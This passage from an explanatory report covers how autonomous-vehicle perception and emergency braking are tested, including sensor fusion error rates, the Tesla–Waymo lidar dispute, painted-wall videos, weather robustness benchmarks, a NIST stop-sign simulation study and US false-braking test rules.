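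Two checks compare camera outputs with one another. *AD²* (2026) uses a model to look for irregularities between cameras with overlapping views and between successive frames. *Multi-Task Consistency-based Detection of Adversarial Attacks* (2026) compares the detector's boxes with the output of a second model that outlines each object pixel by pixel. Both checks target the disturbances that computed patterns cause. An ordinary photograph of a child would probably pass both, because overlapping cameras would record the same photograph, and the detector and the second model would have learned from similar images.

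*SoK* (2025), a survey of sensor attacks, lists two more methods that check for consistency over time. ADoPT (2023) checks individual lidar points, and PhyScout (2024) detects spoofed sensors more generally. Most of this work tests defences against deliberate attacks, so high detection rates are little evidence of how well the defences would handle posters and litter.

### Combining two sensors

Suppose two sensors each miss 1% of hazards and raise a false alarm for 1% of look-alikes, and that their errors are independent. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a hazard, it misses one only when both sensors fail:

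missed hazards = 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01%

false alarms = 1 − 0.99 × 0.99 = 1.99%

Requiring both sensors to agree reverses the figures.

| Rule | Missed hazards | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| One sensor | 1% | 1% |
| Two sensors, brake if either reports a hazard | 0.01% | 1.99% |
| Two sensors, brake only if both do | 1.99% | 0.01% |
| Three sensors, brake if at least two do | 0.03% | 0.03% |

With two sensors, either rule nearly doubles one error to reduce the other. A third independent sensor allows a majority vote, which reduces both.

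Fixed votes also ignore differences in how reliable each sensor is for each kind of object. Suppose the chance of a real pedestrian is initially about 1%, and a camera report raises it to about 50%, given the error rates above. The radar then records nothing. If the radar misses only 1% of people, the probability falls back to about 1%, but if it misses 40%, the probability falls only to about 29%. When a miss is 100 times as harmful as a false stop, the car should clearly brake at 29%, while 1% is borderline.

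The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that the two sensors' errors are independent. Suppose each sensor misses an object 1% of the time, and half of those misses have a shared cause, such as a parked van that blocks both views. The sensors then fail together about 0.5% of the time, 50 times as often as they would if their errors were independent. Even if they share only a tenth of their misses, they fail together about 11 times as often.

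Different sensors often make errors for the same reason. Heavy rain degrades both cameras and lidar. A mirror can make the same false car appear in both camera and lidar data, at a matching distance. When a camera mistakes blowing paper for a child, the lidar detects the paper too, which appears to confirm the camera's detection but is no evidence of a child. Software can also be a shared cause of error. The *ATLAS* detector that used both camera and lidar data still accepted false vehicles. An attacker can also target both sensors. Two cameras side by side are even less independent, because darkness and glare affect them alike.

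### Cameras alone, or with lidar and radar

Tesla and the driverless taxi company Waymo disagree about whether a car needs sensors other than cameras. In *特斯拉被困纯视觉*, a Chinese commentary critical of Tesla, Eastland (2026) counts eight cameras on a Tesla robotaxi and 13 cameras, four lidars and six radars on Waymo's latest system.

Miller describes an event in April 2019 at which Tesla presented much of its case against lidar. Elon Musk, its chief executive, called lidar "a fool's errand". Andrej Karpathy, who then led its AI work, argued that people drive with their eyes and brains, and that roads, signs and traffic lights are made for vision. He called lidar a shortcut that gives a false sense of progress. Tesla also expected low costs to produce more training data. Miller estimates that in 2019 sensors and computers added about $2,000 to the cost of a Tesla and over $100,000 to a Waymo.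 Tesla had collected over a billion miles of data, and Waymo about 10 million.

In an August 2025 statement reproduced in Electrek's *Elon Musk is lying about Tesla's self-driving* (2025), Musk also argued that lidar and radar reduce safety because of "sensor contention", asking, "If lidars/radars disagree with cameras, which one wins?" He added that lidar works poorly in snow, rain and dust. Tesla began removing radar from new cars in 2021. Thubron's *Tesla is dropping ultrasonic sensors from new vehicles* reports the company's claim that its camera-only cars kept or improved their safety results.

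Tesla once described radar on its website as a source of data on "a redundant wavelength" that works through heavy rain, fog and dust, in a passage preserved by IPVM. In 2021 Musk told Electrek that vision with high-resolution radar would be better than vision alone, but that no such radar existed. Tesla later fitted a high-resolution radar to some cars. TeslaMagz quotes Musk as saying that it "just can't compare" to cameras, so the company switched it off. He may be right about that radar, but the quotation includes no test results.

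Waymo argues that each sensor provides something the others lack. According to *Musk a qualifié le lidar de « quête vaine »*, a French report from August 2026, Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov said that cameras provide detailed colour images, lidar maps the surroundings in three dimensions and radar measures speed directly. He argued that camera-only systems reach their safety limits well before they are good enough to drive with nobody at the wheel. Lambert (2026) reports in *Waymo takes a shot at Tesla's self-driving* that Waymo calls the plan to develop driver assistance into full self-driving a "false summit".

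The cost argument has weakened since 2019. Teslarati quotes Uber's chief executive as saying that a solid-state lidar costs $500, though Uber has an interest in the dispute because it works with companies that use lidar. The fact that people drive with two eyes is weak evidence that a car with cameras is safe. As EVKX's *Camera-Only vs Multimodal Sensing* argues, people also move their heads, use memory and physical intuition, and can stop when unsure.

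Musk raises a serious question about which sensor wins when they disagree. The software should give more weight to the one that is more reliable for that kind of object in those conditions. He is right that a bad rule can make things worse, since braking whenever either sensor reports a hazard nearly doubles false alarms in the example above. Electrek, which disputes his conclusion, accepts that poorly combined data adds noise. But software that can detect when a sensor is unreliable can ignore it at those times and still use it at others, which is impossible if the sensor has been removed.

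The Tesla that braked for a projected pedestrian had radar, which shows that a second type of sensor does not by itself prevent false braking. The camera caused the mistake and the radar correctly detected no one, so the case does not support using cameras alone. Lidar would have provided stronger evidence than radar because it normally detects a person at short range. If it had found only flat road where the figure appeared, that would have been a good reason to doubt the camera.

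Miller cites two fatal crashes in Florida, in 2016 and 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit the sides of white lorries against a bright sky, as evidence of the limits of vision. Tesla's cars of that period also had a forward-facing radar, which the company did not begin removing until 2021. The crashes show that a camera can miss a large hazard and that an additional sensor may not prevent the collision. They don't show how cars with radar compare with cars without it, so they support a narrower conclusion than critics of Tesla sometimes draw.

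In October 2024 NHTSA opened an inquiry into Tesla's camera-based Full Self-Driving (FSD) package after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. The inquiry covered about 2.4 million cars from the 2016 to 2024 model years. When Tesla decided to drop radar, some of its engineers warned that raindrops or bright sunlight could obscure the cameras, according to Washington Post reporting summarised in InsideEVs' *Elon Musk Overruled Tesla Engineers Who Said Removing Radar Would Be Problematic*. Some patterns in the complaints about false braking also matched the removal of radar, though NHTSA did not establish that it caused them.

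CFi.CN's *Waymo警告特斯拉纯视觉不安全 自动驾驶多传感器更可靠* (2026) reports that Waymo has about 4,000 robotaxis in 14 US cities, provides about 500,000 paid rides a week and has driven more than 200 million miles. Eastland counted only about 20 Tesla robotaxis running without a safety monitor in June 2026, though InsideEVs reported in November that Tesla's driverless Cybercab was available in Dallas. Waymo's record shows that driving with cameras, lidar and radar can work on a large scale, but not that all three are necessary, because the companies also differ in their software, maps and choice of routes. A fair test would train the same system with and without lidar and radar, then count both false braking and missed hazards, but neither company appears to have published one.

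### The painted wall

In March 2025 Mark Rober, a YouTuber and former NASA engineer, published the best-known public comparison. He drove his own Tesla Model Y, with Autopilot on, and a car with Luminar's lidar through six tests. Jalopnik's *Tesla's Alleged Self-Driving Tech Defeated By YouTuber With Cartoon-Style Foam Wall* reports that both cars stopped for a child-sized mannequin standing in the road and for one that moved out from behind a car. The Tesla also stopped in front of dazzling lights, but it hit the mannequin in fog. In the last test, it drove through a foam wall painted to look like the road behind it. Tangermann's *Tesla Fans Furious at Video of Tesla Crashing Into Wall* adds that the Tesla also failed in simulated rain and that the lidar car passed every test.

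The wall poses the opposite problem to the blowing paper. It is a solid object with a picture of an empty road on it, so a system that mistakes the picture for a real road misses the hazard. Measuring depth resolves the ambiguity in this case, because a lidar return from a surface across the whole lane is enough reason to stop.

Critics pointed out that Rober used Autopilot, not the more advanced FSD. Luminar supplied the other car, and *Busted* (2025), published on the Tesla-friendly site Tesla North, describes Luminar's branding and staff in the video as a conflict of interest. It also says the video combined takes, one with Autopilot engaged at 39 mph and another with it engaged at 42 mph, much closer to the wall. The Verge's *Mark Rober's Tesla video was more than a little weird* objects to the word "self-driving" in the video's title because neither car was self-driving.

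Autopilot also switched off shortly before the impact. Rober released footage in response and said Autopilot switched off 17 frames before the car hit the wall, without his touching the pedals. If the video ran at 30 frames a second, that is about 0.57 seconds, or 11 metres at 42 mph. Hard braking at 7 m/s² from that speed takes about 25 metres. The car was therefore already too close to stop when Autopilot switched off, so the switch-off doesn't explain the failure. Autopilot's late engagement is a better objection, because it may have given the system less time to detect the wall.

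Another YouTuber, Kyle Paul, repeated the wall test on a closed course with FSD on. *Another YouTuber Attempted To Fool Tesla's FSD With A Fake Wall* (Dnistran, 2025) reports that an older Model Y failed on every attempt and the driver had to brake. Futurism quotes Paul as saying that the car detected the wall only when it was almost touching it. A Cybertruck with newer cameras, computer and software displayed the wall early and stopped every time.

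The Cybertruck's result shows that cameras can distinguish a painted road from a real one. One cue is how quickly things grow in the image as the car approaches. A car travelling at 40 mph towards a wall 60 metres away covers about 9 metres in half a second, and everything painted on the wall grows by about 18%. A real hill a kilometre away would grow by less than 1%. The older car either didn't use this cue or couldn't measure it well enough. The two cars had different cameras, computers and software, so the test cannot show which change mattered.

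Neither video can show how often such failures occur on real roads, where painted walls are extremely rare. Rober's fog and rain tests are closer to ordinary driving, but he tested only one car of each type. All six of his tests also put something in the road that the car should have stopped for, so a car that brakes for everything, even a sheet of paper, would have passed them all.

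## How perception is tested across weather, light and surroundings

A car that can tell a child from a picture of one on a dry afternoon may not be able to do so in fog, after dark or in an unfamiliar town. Robustness is how well performance holds when inputs differ from those in training, so a claim of robustness means little without saying how they differ. Weather, light or a dirty lens can degrade the image. The car can also encounter places and objects that weren't in its training data, or someone can deliberately mislead it.

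### Why one kind of robustness does not imply another

The National Academies describe racing drones that beat the Swiss champion by half a second. After a small change to the track, human champions easily outflew them, because what the drones had learned did not carry over to the new layout. The images were fine, and the drones' weakness was in flying rather than seeing, but a detector can have similar trouble with unfamiliar objects. A detector that copes well with fog might still miss a pedestrian in a dinosaur costume on a clear day.

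Tampering can also make a sign harder to detect in good visibility. In one simulated test, Vassilev and colleagues altered a stop sign's contrast, texture and colour under a clear sky and a high sun. At the distance where the car needed to start stopping, five detectors gave the sign an average score of about 0.40. In similar weather, they had given an ordinary sign more than 0.75 well before that point.

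Robustness to one kind of degraded image may not extend to another. Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026), in *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, found that fog reduced the accuracy of five detectors by at most 3%, while night reduced it by at least half.

### Adding computed fog and blur to recorded images

The cheapest test is to alter a recorded image with a program and run the detector again. The objects haven't moved, so the original labels still apply. A common formula for fog mixes each pixel with the colour of the fog:

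foggy pixel = t × clear pixel + (1 − t) × fog colour, where t = e^(−density × distance)

For example, in fog with a density of 0.03 per metre, a pedestrian 25 metres away keeps 47% of her contrast and one 75 metres away keeps 11%. A program that adds realistic fog to an image therefore needs the distance to everything in it. If it whitens the whole image evenly, nearby objects will be too faint or distant ones too clear.

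In *Putting Image Manipulations in Context*, Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues (2018) used distances from stereo images to simulate haze and defocus more realistically. They tested several person detectors with these effects and with simpler image changes. Some detectors failed badly after changes that a person would barely notice.

*Putting Image Manipulations in Context* measured the effect of degraded images by how many false alarms a developer would have to accept after lowering the confidence threshold enough to detect the pedestrian again. In the worst examples shown, moderate blur or haze multiplied one detector's necessary false alarm rate by between 1,000 and 100,000. At the upper end, a detector that had raised one false alarm in 10,000 images would raise ten in every image.

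*Estimating the Brittleness of AI* (Lohn, 2020) reports that the performance of image models falls only gradually as inputs become less familiar. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding, but both can be true. Average performance over thousands of images can decline smoothly while the detector suddenly misses individual pedestrians, and a car has to brake for each one.

Later benchmarks made such tests routine. In *Benchmarking robustness in object detection*, standard detectors fell to between 30% and 60% of their original performance on altered images. Becker, Weiss and colleagues (2026) introduced the COCO-Degradation benchmark in *A Causally Grounded Taxonomy for Image Degradation Robustness Evaluation*. They applied 59 kinds of alteration to 5,000 images at five levels of severity, producing nearly 1.5 million test images.

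The benchmark's main lesson is that severity levels can differ between programs. Becker and colleagues compared two programs that both offer "Gaussian blur" at levels 1 to 5, and found that the same level meant different amounts of blur. They also warn that a detector that tolerates Gaussian blur may still fail on blur from movement or poor focus. The steps between levels can also be uneven within a single program. *RESBev* (2026) describes a darkness test that reduces brightness to 85%, 32.5% and 30% of the original. A detector's performance could drop sharply between levels 1 and 2, then appear to stabilise because levels 2 and 3 are almost the same.

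Simulated weather also omits some effects of real weather. For *S2R-Bench*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) drove about 700 kilometres around Beijing in winter and compared their recordings with simulated versions of the same conditions. When it really snows, ice and water droplets can block the sensors and snow may cover the cars ahead, but a program that adds falling flakes to a picture of a clean car reproduces neither effect.

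### Recording in real bad weather

Mahin and colleagues used recordings of real weather instead of computed weather. They trained five detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from one driving dataset, then tested them without further training on recordings of fog, rain, snow and night from another. They measured accuracy with average precision, a score that accounts for both missed objects and false detections.

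| Condition | Test images | Loss of accuracy, all classes | Loss of accuracy, people only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 490 | 0–3% | 9–13% |
| Rain | 1,661 | 19–35% | 21–27% |
| Snow | 496 | 16–24% | 1–11% |
| Night | 487 | 50–63% | 35–49% |

The figures for people are more reliable than the overall scores, which weight cars, buses, trucks and people equally. The night images contain 829 people but only 22 trucks, and one of the better detectors found five of those trucks. Finding a few more could have changed its overall score noticeably.

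Mahin and colleagues attribute the losses to weather and light alone, although the two datasets also differ in other ways, such as where the images come from. Those other differences seem to have had little effect, because accuracy did not fall in fog, and the fog images come from the same dataset as the night images.

Real bad-weather data is hard to collect. DAWN, a public dataset of traffic in fog, rain, snow and sand, has 1,027 images, and another, Foggy Driving, has 101. *Diffusion-Based Restoration for Multi-Modal 3D Object Detection in Adverse Weather* (2025) drew its 442 real fog samples from a dataset recorded over more than 10,000 kilometres of driving. Testers also can't repeat the same storm with and without a child in the road.

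On test tracks that make their own rain, the actual rainfall can differ from the setting. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* (Xia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) cites measurements from a German facility where a setting of 50 millimetres an hour produced about 31. Rain also varied from place to place in the researchers' own test area, which measured only 2.4 by 7.2 metres. In another experiment the paper cites, the number of points a lidar recorded from its target fell as the rain grew heavier, then partly recovered at the heaviest setting. The researchers who ran that experiment attributed the recovery to a change of nozzles, which altered the size and spread of the drops. A car that passes at a setting of 50 millimetres an hour on one track may therefore fail at the same setting on another.

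### Simulated and generated roads

A simulator can repeat exactly the same scene in different weather, and no one gets hurt if the car fails to brake. Because the software places every object, its labels are perfect in principle, but developers still have to include them. *FogDrive* (2026), a dataset made in the CARLA driving simulator, has fog at three calibrated densities but no pedestrian labels yet, so it cannot show how many pedestrians a detector misses. About a fifth of its front-camera images contain no labelled object and could be useful for counting false detections.

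Newer tools generate the scene with a trained model instead of building it from programmed objects. Waymo (2026) presented one, based on Google DeepMind's Genie 3, that produces matching camera and lidar data. Engineers can change the weather or time of day with a written instruction, or add something the company's cars may never have encountered. Waymo's examples include an elephant, a pedestrian dressed as a T-rex and a tumbleweed the size of a car. The last two test perception well because the pedestrian doesn't look like a person and the tumbleweed may weigh very little despite its size.

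Waymo's announcement gives no error rates for the car in these scenes or for the scenes themselves. The generated lidar data need particular scrutiny because Waymo trained the model to turn knowledge from ordinary video into lidar data, so the points for a rare object are partly an informed guess. A generated sheet of blowing paper might look perfect on camera but have the wrong lidar points, and lidar points are some of the best evidence that the object isn't a child.

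Wayve, a British company, has released early results for a similar model, GAIA-3. According to Autonomous Vehicle International, Wayve reports that test results from its generated scenes closely match those from real driving. This is the right comparison, but outsiders would need the individual results to judge the claim, including how often both kinds of test found the same failures.

Generated weather can also introduce errors. *RealWeather* (2026) describes a model that changes the weather in real driving images. When one training step was left out, glare in the original image could cause the model to add unnatural rain or snow. If a detector then reports an object in the false snow, it may do so only because of the generator's error.

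### Checking that irrelevant changes make no difference

An invariance test changes an input in a way that should not matter and checks that the output stays the same. If a detector finds a pedestrian in an image but not in a slightly darker copy, at least one of the results is wrong. Testers can tell this without knowing whether a pedestrian was there, so the test needs no labels and developers can run it on any recorded drive.

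*Benchmarking Image Perturbations for Testing Automated Driving Assistance Systems* (2025) applied 38 categories of image change to two driver-assistance systems, and every category exposed failures. The researchers tested both the perception models alone and the complete systems.

A system can pass an invariance test by being consistently wrong. If a detector marks a poster as a child in both the original image and a darker copy, its output hasn't changed, so it passes. Testers therefore also need changes that should alter the detector's output, such as replacing a child with a picture of a child.

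Testers need to choose carefully which outputs should stay the same when conditions change. A detector should still detect a pedestrian in light fog, but the fog is a good reason for a lower confidence score or a lower vehicle speed. A test that required identical scores would penalise the detector for being appropriately less certain.

### The NIST stop-sign study

All these methods can show that detection gets worse, but not the point at which it becomes too poor for safe driving. *Robustness of Object Detection of Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that the industry has no standard way to find that point. In their study for NIST, Vassilev and colleagues propose one for a single manoeuvre, stopping at a stop sign.

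In their CARLA simulations, a car drives at a steady 30 mph along a straight road towards the sign. Five detectors, all trained on the COCO image collection, score the sign as the car approaches: YOLOv8, YOLOv9, RT-DETR and two versions of DETR. The researchers set any score below 0.20 to zero, then calculated the mean of the five scores and their standard deviation, which measures how much the scores vary between detectors.

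The car passes if the mean score reaches 0.75 before the car is within its stopping distance, set at 25.55 metres for a dry road. On a graph of mean score against distance, the passing region is a rectangle in one corner, called the safety quadrant. Once the mean enters this region, it must stay at 0.75 or above as the car gets closer, because a sudden loss of confidence could make the car release its brakes. If one of the five detectors misses the sign completely, the other four must average about 0.94 for the mean to reach 0.75.

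The first set of simulations varied cloud, rain, fog, sun height and sun direction, with three settings for each. The researchers combined these with four levels of occlusion, from a fully visible sign to a badly obscured one, and ran all 972 combinations. The second set added 1,056 scenarios with more severe weather, more obstructions and altered signs.

Fog and the height of the sun had more influence than the other weather and light settings. As the fog setting rose from 0% to 67%, YOLOv8's average score fell at every level of occlusion. Its scores varied most when dense fog coincided with a sun 10 degrees below the horizon. Poor conditions also hurt detection more at longer distances, where the sign takes up fewer pixels.

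The researchers describe several approaches in detail.

| Simulated scene | Mean score at 25.55 metres | Distance at which the mean reaches 0.75 |
|---|---|---|
| Clear day, sign fully visible | Above 0.75 | Well before 25.55 m |
| Clear day, ambulance hides part of the sign | About 0 | 13.55 m |
| Rainy night, same ambulance | About 0 | About 12.55 m |
| Rainy day, same ambulance | 0.05 | 11–12 m |
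| Night with cloud, rain and fog, same ambulance | About 0 | 11–12 m |
| Low sun, heaviest rain, 57% fog, tree in front | 0.70 | 19.55 m briefly, then about 8 m |
| Clear day, altered sign | 0.40 | About 8 m |
| Low sun, 71% fog, altered sign | 0.02 | 11–12 m |

In the four scenes with the ambulance, occlusion caused most of the delay. The ambulance alone delayed confident detection until the sign was 13.55 metres away, and adding rain, fog or darkness delayed it by only another metre or two. Perhaps too little of the sign was visible from farther away for the weather to matter much. A map showing the sign might have helped where a better camera for fog would not.

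Even a metre or two can matter at that range. A car that recognises the sign at 11.5 metres and instantly brakes at 7 m/s² still passes it at about 10 mph.

Confidence didn't always rise as the car got closer. On the rainy night, the mean reached 0.68 at 16.55 metres and then fell to 0.55 three metres later. With the tree in front of the sign, it passed 0.75 at 19.55 metres and immediately fell again. A test that recorded only the first successful detection would have missed these drops.

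These scenes are illustrations, and Vassilev and colleagues give no failure rate, saying only that a "significant portion" of the scenarios went well. Another of their scenes, meant to show sun glare, is doubtful evidence because its listed sun angle is 10 degrees below the horizon, which they treat as night elsewhere. They also acknowledge that CARLA simplifies weather and doesn't reproduce a real camera's motion blur.

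To check the simulations, a human driver took a real vehicle towards a stop sign with a person standing partly in front of the sign, while the detectors ran without controlling the vehicle. At 10 mph, the mean passed 0.75 at about 28 metres and stayed high until about 12 metres. It dropped from 0.85 to 0.15 at around 10 metres, then recovered at about 7 metres, just before the stopping distance of 6 metres. At 25 mph, the mean was still zero at the stopping distance of 19 metres and reached 0.75 only at about 13 metres.

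The two drives confirm that late and unstable detection can happen outside a simulator. There was only one drive at each speed, so the later detection at the higher speed could have been caused by a small difference in where the person stood rather than by the speed.

The fog results are harder to reconcile with the real-weather tests, in which fog barely reduced accuracy. The fog in the real images may have been thinner, and CARLA's 67% is a software setting rather than a visibility distance. No one can tell whether the two studies disagree until testers report visibility in metres.

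### What agreement between detectors can show

Vassilev and colleagues use the spread of the five detectors' scores as a rough measure of uncertainty. A wide spread is a useful warning because the detectors can't all be right, but a narrow spread is much harder to interpret. In the drive at 25 mph, for example, all five detectors wrongly agreed at the stopping distance that there was no sign.

Like the paired sensors in the earlier example, these detectors can fail together. They processed the same image and had learned from the same collection, so a person standing in front of the sign could affect all of them. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that the performance of four detectors, three versions of YOLO and one RT-DETR, declined in a similar way as image quality worsened. This is a reason not to treat their results as four independent checks, although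 it doesn't prove that they missed the same objects.

In a test, the researchers can recognise a low mean score with a narrow spread as a failure because they know a road sign is there. A car on the road can't distinguish this failure from an empty roadside, where every detector should also give a score of zero.

Agreement among detectors is no more reliable as evidence that something is present. Five detectors that learned from COCO what stop signs look like would probably all give a high score to a sharp picture of a stop sign on an advertisement. Adding a sixth trained on the same images would do little to expose the mistake. A map, or a model trained to judge a sign by its surroundings, would be a better check because its errors are more likely to have different causes.

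### Whether these tests count false alarms

Every scene that Vassilev and colleagues describe contains a stop sign, so a detector that reported a stop sign with a score of 1 in every image would pass them all. The safety quadrant therefore tests only for missed signs, and it needs a matching set of scenes without stop signs to test for false detections.

Other studies do count false alarms, including those by Pezzementi and colleagues and by Mahin and colleagues. The latter reports precision, the share of detections that are correct, and recall, the share of real objects found. One detector, YOLO11m, found 55% of people on clear days and 36% at night, while its precision stayed at about 75%. Another, Faster R-CNN, found 81% of cars on clear days and 69% at night, but its precision for cars fell from 48% to 18%, which means it went from about one false detection for each correct one to more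 than four. Measuring recall alone would miss most of that change.

*Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving* (Taylor, Picón and Dhakal, 2026) shows most clearly how false alarms increase when a detector is set to miss fewer objects. The paper adjusts a fixed detector's threshold for each kind of weather so that it misses no more than 20% of labelled objects. On DAWN's images of fog, rain, snow and sand, this resulted in between 1.6 and 6.2 false alarms per image. On night images from another dataset, the detector missed 28% to 36% of objects with a threshold chosen for clear days, and reducing that to 20% resulted in between 43 and 117 false alarms per image.

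At 20 images a second, even 43 false alarms per image add up to 860 a second. Some may be real objects that annotators forgot to label, and tracking would remove many others, but a car would still need much more evidence before braking for any of the rest.

Taylor and colleagues propose that the developer first decide how many false alarms are worth accepting to avoid one miss. The software then applies the braking rule described earlier to each detection. At 100 false alarms per miss, it keeps any detection with at least about a 1% chance of being real.

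Most weather research obscures the trade-off between missed hazards and false alarms because the usual score, average precision, summarises performance over all thresholds. A car runs at only one threshold, chosen by the developer. Two detectors can have the same average precision even if one would raise far more false alarms at that threshold.

Tests also need scenes in which the system should detect nothing. If a test counts only the hazards a system finds, lowering the detection threshold in fog will look like an improvement, and drivers will discover the false braking later. Murschitz (2018), in *Testing robustness of Computer Vision*, calls some of these scenes "negative test cases", such as images from a blocked or faulty camera. A good algorithm should mark such an image as invalid instead of reporting objects that aren't there.

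None of these weather studies measures how often a car brakes for a look-alike. A test that measures this has to include look-alikes, real hazards and a braking system.

### A test plan for the blowing paper

The plan below varies six factors, with five settings for each. All the settings are illustrative.

| Factor | Settings |
|---|---|
| Light | Midday sun, overcast, low sun ahead, dusk, street-lit night |
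| Weather | Dry, light rain, heavy rain, thin fog, thick fog |
| Car's speed | 10, 15, 20, 25, 30 mph |
| Distance at which the object appears | 15, 20, 30, 40, 60 metres |
| Object's speed across the road | 0, 1, 2, 3, 4 metres per second |
| Background | Open road, parked cars, hedge, shop windows, pedestrian crossing |

Testing every combination would take 5⁶ = 15,625 tests. Vassilev and colleagues ran into the same problem with their 972 combinations, and it kept them from adding factors or using finer settings.

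Pairwise testing covers every pair of settings at least once, such as low sun with light rain, or 30 mph with parked cars. Six factors form 15 pairs, and each pair has 25 combinations of settings, for a total of 375. Each test covers 15 of these combinations, so at least 25 tests are needed.

Exactly 25 are also enough. Number each factor's settings from 0 to 4, and let a and b each run from 0 to 4, giving 25 tests. Then choose the settings as follows, subtracting 5 until each result is between 0 and 4:

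light = a; weather = b; car's speed = a + b; distance = a + 2b; object's speed = a + 3b; background = a + 4b

For example, a = 2 and b = 3 gives low sun, thin fog, 10 mph, 40 metres, 1 metre per second and a pedestrian crossing. If a pair of settings is impossible on the track, testers have to replace the test that includes it and may need a few extra tests to cover the other pairs it would have covered.

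Testers run each of the 25 tests four times, for a total of 100 runs, changing only what appears in the road: a sheet of paper with a life-like photograph of a child, a blank sheet of the same size, a soft pedestrian dummy, or nothing. Wind varies between runs, so a motor should pull the sheets across the road on a thin line. The motor and line should also run when the road is otherwise empty, to check whether the car reacts to the equipment.

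If the car brakes on the empty road, the cause must be the light, the weather, the background or the equipment. Comparing the empty road with the blank sheet shows the effect of a small, lightweight object. Comparing the blank and printed sheets shows the effect of the picture alone, since both sheets have the same weight, shape and movement. This second comparison is an invariance test, because printing a photograph on the paper shouldn't change whether the car brakes. The dummy provides the opposite check, because it should make the car brake.

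The illustrative results below show why all four are necessary.

| System | Braked on empty road | Braked for blank sheet | Braked for printed sheet | Braked for dummy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 of 25 | 1 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| B | 0 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| C | 7 of 25 | 7 of 25 | 8 of 25 | 25 of 25 |
| D | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 0 of 25 | 17 of 25 |

The first three systems brake for the printed sheet about equally often, but for different reasons. System A classifies the picture as a child, System B brakes for small objects regardless of what they show, and System C reacts to something in the surroundings. Training on more pictures of people might help A but would do little for B or C. System D never brakes for paper, so a test without the dummy would rank it first even though it fails to brake for eight pedestrians.

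The printed sheet and the dummy differ in size, depth and radar reflection, so comparing them cannot show how a successful system tells them apart. A life-size photograph on thin paper would remove the difference in size. If a system that had passed then braked for the photograph, it had probably been relying on size.

Testers should record what the detector reports as well as what the brakes do. Suppose System A's detector marks the printed child as a person in 20 tests but the car brakes in only nine. Later steps corrected the other 11 mistakes, so a score for the detector alone would overstate the false braking. If the car brakes when the detector has reported nobody, as it could with an overcautious planner, that score would not show the false braking.

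Testers should measure the braking as well as count the stops, because a brief slowdown from 30 to 27 mph and a full emergency stop would count the same. For the sheets and the empty road, they should record the hardest deceleration and the total speed lost. For the dummy, they should record when braking began and the speed of any impact. Impact speed matters because a car at 30 mph that takes 0.4 seconds to react can't avoid a dummy that appears 15 metres ahead, even on a dry road, but it can brake enough to hit the dummy much more slowly.

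Each setting appears in five of the 25 tests, so a strong effect should be visible. If System C brakes on the empty road in all five tests with low sun and in only two of the other 20, the sun is probably the cause. Testers can then repeat one of the failed tests and change one factor at a time.

Covering every pair still leaves out most larger combinations. For any three factors, the 25 tests include only 25 of the 125 possible combinations, and covering all 125 would take at least that many tests. This is a weakness because some of the worst cases in the NIST study combined rain, fog, low sun and a partly hidden sign.

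A simulator can fill some of the gap by running all 15,625 combinations in each of the four road conditions, for a total of 62,500 runs. Testers can then check the simulator against the 100 track runs. If the results differ on when the car brakes for the printed sheet, testers shouldn't rely on the simulator for combinations they never tried on the track. Estimating a failure rate is a separate statistical problem and, for rare failures, requires far more than 100 track runs.

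## How much testing is enough to trust the brakes

The US standard for automatic emergency braking, FMVSS 127, includes two tests in which the car should not brake. In the first, it drives at 80 km/h (50 mph) towards a steel plate lying flat in its lane, like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate is 2.4 metres wide, 3.7 metres long and 25 millimetres thick. A car can safely drive over it, but metal reflects radar strongly. In the second, the car drives at the same speed between two stationary dummy cars 4.5 metres apart, as it might between parked cars on a city street.

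Testers run each scenario with and without pressing the brake pedal. To pass, the car's automatic braking must add less than 0.25 g (about 2.5 m/s²) to any deceleration from the pedal, according to the current regulation, eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*.

The limit applies to the hardest moment of braking, not to the speed lost. Losing 10 mph over three seconds, typical of the milder complaints in the Tesla inquiry, is about 0.15 g and would be within the limit. Consumer Reports asked for a limit of zero because passengers notice braking at 0.25 g and it could distract the driver. NHTSA replied that very light automatic braking is hard to distinguish from wind and engine drag, and is unlikely to cause a crash.

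Neither test includes a depiction, a phantom or light debris. The standard's test conditions also exclude debris on the road surface, rain, fog, a low sun ahead and overhead structures.

Both false-braking tests take place only in daylight, although the standard also tests braking for pedestrians in the dark. A manufacturer could make its system more sensitive at night to pass the pedestrian tests, and neither test would detect the unnecessary stops this caused.

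### Calls to drop or widen the tests

NHTSA proposed both tests in 2023 and kept them in the final rule of May 2024, despite objections from much of the industry. The Automotive Safety Council, a suppliers' group, argued that a manufacturer could program a car to pass any specific false-braking test, and that current sensors were less prone to the errors the two tests were designed to find. Volkswagen and Hyundai questioned whether the scenarios resembled real driving. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents carmakers, said that two scenarios could not show how well a system distinguishes real emergencies from false ones.

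NHTSA agreed that the tests were far from comprehensive but defended them as a minimum that would stop new systems from repeating known mistakes. It also noted that the critics had not suggested additional tests. Manufacturers remain responsible for false braking that the tests don't cover, and the agency can treat too much of it as a safety defect.

The critics are right that passing the tests is weak evidence of how a car will react to a picture of a child. But this is a better reason to add varied, unannounced scenarios than to have no tests. Announcing the kind of test but not the exact object would make it harder to program a car just to pass.

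Porsche asked NHTSA to match the false-braking tests in UN Regulation 152, which many other countries use. The UN regulation has a similar test with a gap between vehicles, and includes curved roads and turns. NHTSA accepted that these scenarios were realistic but did not add them. None of the UN scenarios that NHTSA describes contains a depiction of a hazard. According to the Automotive Safety Council, Euro NCAP, the European programme that rates new cars for buyers, had no false-braking test at the time.

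NHTSA also considered two alternatives to track tests. One would have required manufacturers to keep records of their efforts to prevent false braking. The other would have required cars to store data whenever automatic braking cut their speed by more than 20 km/h (12 mph). Volkswagen objected that judging whether a stop was justified would usually require camera images, which most current vehicles could not store. Bosch made a similar point about the limits of data recorders.

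Their objection explains why false braking is hard to count. A record of speed and brake pressure can show that a car stopped hard, but not whether it stopped for a child or a photograph of one. NHTSA adopted neither alternative, but when it investigates a defect, it can still demand any data the manufacturer already collects.

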